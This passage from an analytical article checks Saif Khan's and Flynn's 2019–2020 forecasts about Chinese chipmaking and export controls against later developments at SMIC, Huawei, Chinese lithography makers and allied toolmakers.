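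Khan's official biographies list his posts without dates. According to IFP's *Saif Khan*, he was director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, senior adviser to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and counselor to the Commerce Secretary. His biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, also lists the National Security Council post. He almost certainly held that post in October 2022, because the CSET group had joined the administration by then and the House committee didn't exist until January 2023.

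Khan's position in October 2023 is less clear. He was probably at the Commerce Department when it issued the rules of December 2024 and January 2025, because IFP lists that job first and seems to put the latest post at the top. IFP says he was the secretary's principal adviser on AI policy, while the department's page on him gives his title as Senior Advisor to the Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies. Neither title shows that he drafted those rules.

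The controls share Khan's papers' focus on tools, the 16 nm threshold and the use of the foreign direct product rule, but this doesn't prove that they came directly from his work, because other people were proposing similar policies. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress, recommended export controls on China in 2021. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that the commission and CSET were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. The general ban on AI chips also contradicted what Khan had published 21 months earlier. He may have changed his mind, or colleagues may have overruled him.

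### Khan's later views

By 2025 Khan was defending the chip ban. Trump had suggested he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its B300 chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Khan told The Wire China that selling unlimited numbers of such chips would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said that even at half performance the chip would beat the H100. Khan then joined the Institute for Progress, which lists two reports under his name on whether to sell advanced Nvidia chips to China. The first, from October 2025, covers the B30A, and the second, from December, covers the H200 and H100.

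This is a change from his earlier position. The 2020 papers allowed for chip controls once tool controls had worked, but only against particular users and uses. In January 2021 Khan warned that broad chip controls could "severely and irreparably harm" the American semiconductor industry. That hasn't happened to Nvidia, which was worth $4 trillion by 2025. Demand from the AI boom far outweighed its lost sales in China. Khan could hardly have counted on that demand in 2021, but it removes one of his main reasons for keeping the Chinese market open.

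Khan's forecasts are harder to judge because he worked on government policy that could help shape the outcome. He forecast that China would depend on allied tools for at least another decade, then helped to restrict those tools. The restrictions could prolong China's dependence by keeping out foreign expertise, or shorten it by giving Chinese toolmakers customers who can't buy elsewhere.

Khan and Flynn's conditional forecast is hard to test, because if China builds advanced fabs anyway, the people who designed the controls can reply that the denial of tools was never complete. In Senate testimony given after he had moved to Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that the Biden administration wasn't "decisive or rapid enough". He may well be right, but he and Khan both have a stake in blaming the execution rather than the idea. Flynn's warning about import substitution is easier to test, because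 the United States imposed broad chip controls while the tool controls were still incomplete.

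## Has Chinese chipmaking gone as the authors forecast?

Chinese chipmaking has gone only partly as forecast. As Khan forecast, Chinese companies still can't make competitive lithography machines, but Chinese fabs have got further with imported DUV machines than Khan and Flynn expected. The forecasts about a complete cut-off from allied tools remain untested because the cut-off never happened.

| Forecast | Condition | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
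|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, December 2019: China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive lithography industry | None | End of 2029 | Likely to come true |
| Khan, December 2019: Chinese fabs could make 90 nm chips at best | Allies cut off lithography and other advanced tools | "Eventually" | Untested, and probably out of date |
| Khan, April 2020: the allies could keep China from making state-of-the-art AI chips for at least a decade | A concerted allied effort | April 2030 | Wrong at 16 nm, still holding for the newest node |
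| Khan and Flynn, April 2020: Chinese fabs would not get beyond 7 nm | No EUV machines | "Foreseeable future" | SMIC has a 5 nm-class process |
| Khan and Flynn, April 2020: China's share of fab capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3.0% to 0.2% adjusted for quality | Allies deny tools and repairs | When existing tools wear out | Condition not met, and the unadjusted share has probably risen |
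| Khan and Flynn, April 2020: toolmakers would lose little long-term revenue | The same | Long term | Revenue rose, partly because China bought more |

### Lithography machines

Khan's lithography forecast is unconditional, so if it is wrong, the error can't be excused by late or leaky export controls. Khan thought the main bottleneck was know-how that engineers gain only by doing the work, and said he didn't know how long China would need to acquire it. At the time, China's Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was developing 90 nm lithography machines, but there was little evidence that they were reliable or commercially viable.

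Chinese engineers have since moved on to immersion machines. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identified the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from SMEE and a start-up with links to Huawei. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC. The newspaper's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

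ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), so even 20 would be only 15% of its output. A fab also needs machines that stay accurate over thousands of wafers, and nobody has shown that Aishengna's do. The news reports emphasized a June 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that China would produce immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Five untested machines aren't commercial-scale production, so they don't refute that forecast.

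Chinese EUV lithography is further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype with help from former ASML engineers, one way to get the know-how that Khan thought it lacked. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was a realistic date for its first working chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) put the start-up's system three to five years from mass production.

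Khan didn't define "competitive". If it means that a Chinese fab would choose the machine even when it could buy ASML's, he will probably be right at the end of 2029. He could be wrong if the machine also counts as competitive when Chinese fabs use it because they can't get anything better.

The forecast of a 90 nm limit depends on what Chinese toolmakers can supply on their own. It was reasonable in 2019, when the best they had was SMEE's unproven 90 nm machines. But an immersion machine can print 28 nm-class features in a single exposure, so a working Chinese one would take China well past that limit. SMEE also says that more than 90% of the key components in its lithography machines for fabs are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If that is true, a cut-off would do less damage to SMEE's production, although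 the figure doesn't measure how well the machines work.

Besides lithography, Khan's condition covered deposition, etching and process control equipment, which he listed as secondary chokepoints. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, though KLA is easy to outsell there because it mainly sells inspection machines. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, places the remaining gaps in lithography, high-end measurement and the leading edge. A complete cut-off would therefore still hurt Chinese fabs, but probably wouldn't push them all the way back to 90 nm.

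### How far SMIC got without EUV

Governments have fully met one of Khan and Flynn's conditions, a ban on exporting EUV machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there. Khan and Flynn expected the ban to stop Chinese fabs "from progressing beyond 7 nm transistors for the foreseeable future".

SMIC reached 7 nm quickly. In 2022, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study how they were made, identified a 7 nm SMIC chip from a bitcoin-mining machine. In September 2023 it found another in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. The phone processor was the greater achievement because it is much more complex than a mining chip and Huawei needed millions of them. Neither chip contradicts the forecast, which allowed for 7 nm. In December 2025, however, TechInsights reported that SMIC had made a newer Huawei phone processor with a 5 nm-class process, although its transistors were less densely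 packed than those in TSMC's or Samsung's 5 nm chips.

SMIC got this far with multiple patterning. An immersion machine can't print the finest lines of such a chip in one exposure, so the fab splits a layer's pattern between several masks and prints them one after another, each slightly offset from the last. A small misalignment can ruin the chip. The extra exposures also take machine time, so if a layer needs four exposures, a machine can print only a quarter as many of those layers in a day.

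SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but the *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's 910C, then its newest AI chip, was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. The 910C is a 7 nm-class chip, and yields on the harder 5 nm-class process are probably lower.

Taken literally, the forecast was wrong within six years, but it holds up better as a forecast about large-scale production. In August 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry, and SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described this shortage of capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design.

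Khan's April 2020 forecast about state-of-the-art AI chips is harder to judge. Under his 16 nm definition of "state-of-the-art", SMIC's 14 nm chips made the forecast doubtful from the start, and SMIC's later 7 nm AI chips contradict it. Khan could reply that he had assumed a concerted allied effort, which didn't begin until 2023.

Khan also described state-of-the-art chips as belonging to the four newest generations and using technology up to five years old. Which chips meet that description should change as the technology advances. At the end of 2026 the four newest generations are 2, 3, 5 and 7 nm. That includes SMIC's 7 nm chips, but they exceed the age limit because TSMC introduced 7 nm in 2018, and even 5 nm, introduced in 2020, is now too old.

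SMIC's distance from the frontier has hardly changed. It was about five years behind the leaders at 14 nm, four at 7 nm and more than five at the 5 nm class. It is much further behind in volume at the newest nodes. TSMC's 2 nm capacity is rising towards 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026), and SMIC makes nothing comparable. If "state-of-the-art" means the newest node, Khan's forecast will very likely hold until April 2030.

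### Huawei's AI chips

Chinese fabs are less capable than Huawei's output suggests, because TSMC made many of Huawei's processors. TSMC produced the original Ascend 910 in 2019. Huawei then moved production to mainland China and was making the 910B there by 2022, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

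In October 2024, however, TechInsights found a TSMC processor inside Huawei's 910B. TSMC had been making processors that matched Huawei's for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and it stopped supplying Sophgo after the discovery. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that TSMC made more than two million of these processors, enough for about a million 910Cs, which use two each. Sales of the 910B and 910C in 2024 and 2025 are therefore poor evidence of SMIC's progress.

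The newer chips are a better test, but Huawei doesn't publish production figures. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newer Ascend 950DT in one data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei recently raised that chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company also admitted supply couldn't keep up with demand.

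High-bandwidth memory may be one of the scarce components. American controls have cut Chinese companies off from the latest memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei's 950 series is the first to use memory that the company designed itself, but Huawei has said little about how much of it Chinese factories can make. A shortage could hold back Huawei's output even if SMIC's yields improve, and none of Khan and Flynn's forecasts covers this.

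Huawei's next chips are about two to three years behind Nvidia's in published specifications. The Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT with 288 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second, 2.4 times that of the 950. Nvidia's B300, on sale since 2025, has the same amount of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second.

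The gap in computing speed is larger. In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei put the 950 at about one quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second and promised to double that with the 960. Nvidia's H200 already reached two quadrillion in 2024. Huawei hopes to compensate by linking up to 100,000 chips in a cluster, which makes its chip shortage a bigger problem.

### Fab capacity and toolmakers' sales

Khan and Flynn reached their capacity forecast by removing every Chinese-owned fab that works at 45 nm or below and assuming that fabs in democracies would replace the lost production. The removed fabs held 4.6% of the world's wafer capacity, so China's share falls from 15.2% to 10.6%. They accounted for less than a third of China's wafers but more than nine-tenths of its transistors, so its quality-adjusted share falls proportionally more, from 3.0% to 0.2%.

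Khan and Flynn argued that Chinese fabs couldn't maintain their machines without foreign suppliers. They cited the large market for refurbished tools as a sign that repairs are difficult and expensive. Their assumption remains largely untested because foreign companies still service many machines in China. Chinese fabs also had years to buy machines before the allied controls took effect, and could keep buying older models afterwards.

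The rush to buy shows up in toolmakers' accounts. The table compares the shares of company revenue in Khan's 2019 paper with those in the companies' annual reports for 2024:

| Company | Revenue from China, 2019 paper | Revenue from China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 15% | 36% |
| Applied Materials | 30% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 16% | 42% |
| KLA | 16% | 43% |

Some of these sales were for the many older-node fabs that Chinese companies were building, not for stockpiles. But Khan and Flynn's scenario requires the opposite pattern.

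China's wafer capacity has grown, too. In June 2024 SEMI, the trade body whose data Khan and Flynn used, projected that China would be able to make 10.1 million wafers a month in 2025, or 30% of the world's capacity of 33.7 million. That figure probably includes foreign-owned fabs in China, so the comparable figure from Khan and Flynn is the 22.6% they gave for all fabs there, not 15.2%.

The quality-adjusted share is less certain. It must be far above 0.2%, because SMIC and other Chinese companies still run fabs at 45 nm and below, but it may not have risen much above 3%. By Khan and Mann's chip sizes, a 5 nm wafer holds about 1.8 times as many transistors as a 7 nm wafer, and a 2 nm wafer holds more still. TSMC's planned 100,000 wafers a month at 2 nm would count as at least 180,000 at 7 nm, so China's share could fall even if it added a lot of capacity.

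Khan and Flynn were right that toolmakers' revenue would hold up, but partly wrong about why. They expected sales to move from China to democracies, but ASML's sales to China also grew as its total sales rose from €11.8 billion in 2019 to €32.7 billion in 2025. China's share of its sales dropped to about 16% in the first half of 2026, close to the share in Khan's paper. Demand for AI chips elsewhere has so far made up for that decline, much as Khan and Flynn expected.

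They also thought toolmakers would benefit from a weaker Chinese tool industry, but that looks doubtful. ASML's shares fell by more than 7% on the day of the first report about Chinese immersion machines. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation at 30 American and allied chip companies, but it looked at research spending, patents and earnings calls, which would be slow to show a loss of Chinese customers to Chinese toolmakers.

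### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, the historian Chris Miller argued in July 2025 that the controls had held China back and given the United States "a commanding lead in key dimensions" of the AI competition, although he was unsure that the effect would last. He judged the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its AI models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. ITIF, by contrast, holds that the chip controls have sped up China's progress by leading it to replace imports with domestic products.

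They disagree mainly about the 2022 chip ban, and less about tools. ITIF supports the allied controls on chipmaking equipment and writes that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". That is close to Khan and Flynn's original position.

ITIF's best evidence is about how much effort Huawei has made. MITRE (2022), a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that 87% of Huawei's outside investment after the 2019 restrictions went to microelectronics companies, mainly in China. In *Backfire*, a longer ITIF report, Balbontin (2025) calls Huawei more innovative than it was before the controls. Huawei's rotating chairman has thanked the United States for its sanctions (ITIF, *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China’s Chip Breakthroughs*, 2026), but he has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that they backfire. ITIF's example of the 910B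 is weaker than it looks, because TSMC made many of the processors.

China also wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. FDD (2025), a briefing from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and adopted self-sufficiency targets in 2015. Some of the progress since 2019 would have happened without the controls, and Chinese fabs would have had better tools to work with.

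SMIC is already short of advanced capacity, so in the short run more demand for Chinese chips raises prices rather than output. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of it from China. SMIC can't use that money to add capacity unless it can get the machines. So far the controls have probably reduced China's supply of advanced chips on balance, but they have also given its toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML.

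Sales of Nvidia's H200 could test ITIF's argument. If Huawei's orders and prices fall when Chinese companies can buy H200s freely, the chip ban was giving Huawei business. If Huawei still sells everything it can make, the ban was mostly depriving China of chips.

Another test will come as SMIC's imported machines age. ITIF's case would be much stronger if Aishengna's machines went into regular production and SMIC's output of 7 nm chips kept growing without new foreign tools. If output stalled instead, that would support Miller and be the first real evidence for Khan and Flynn's claim that Chinese fabs can't last without allied suppliers.
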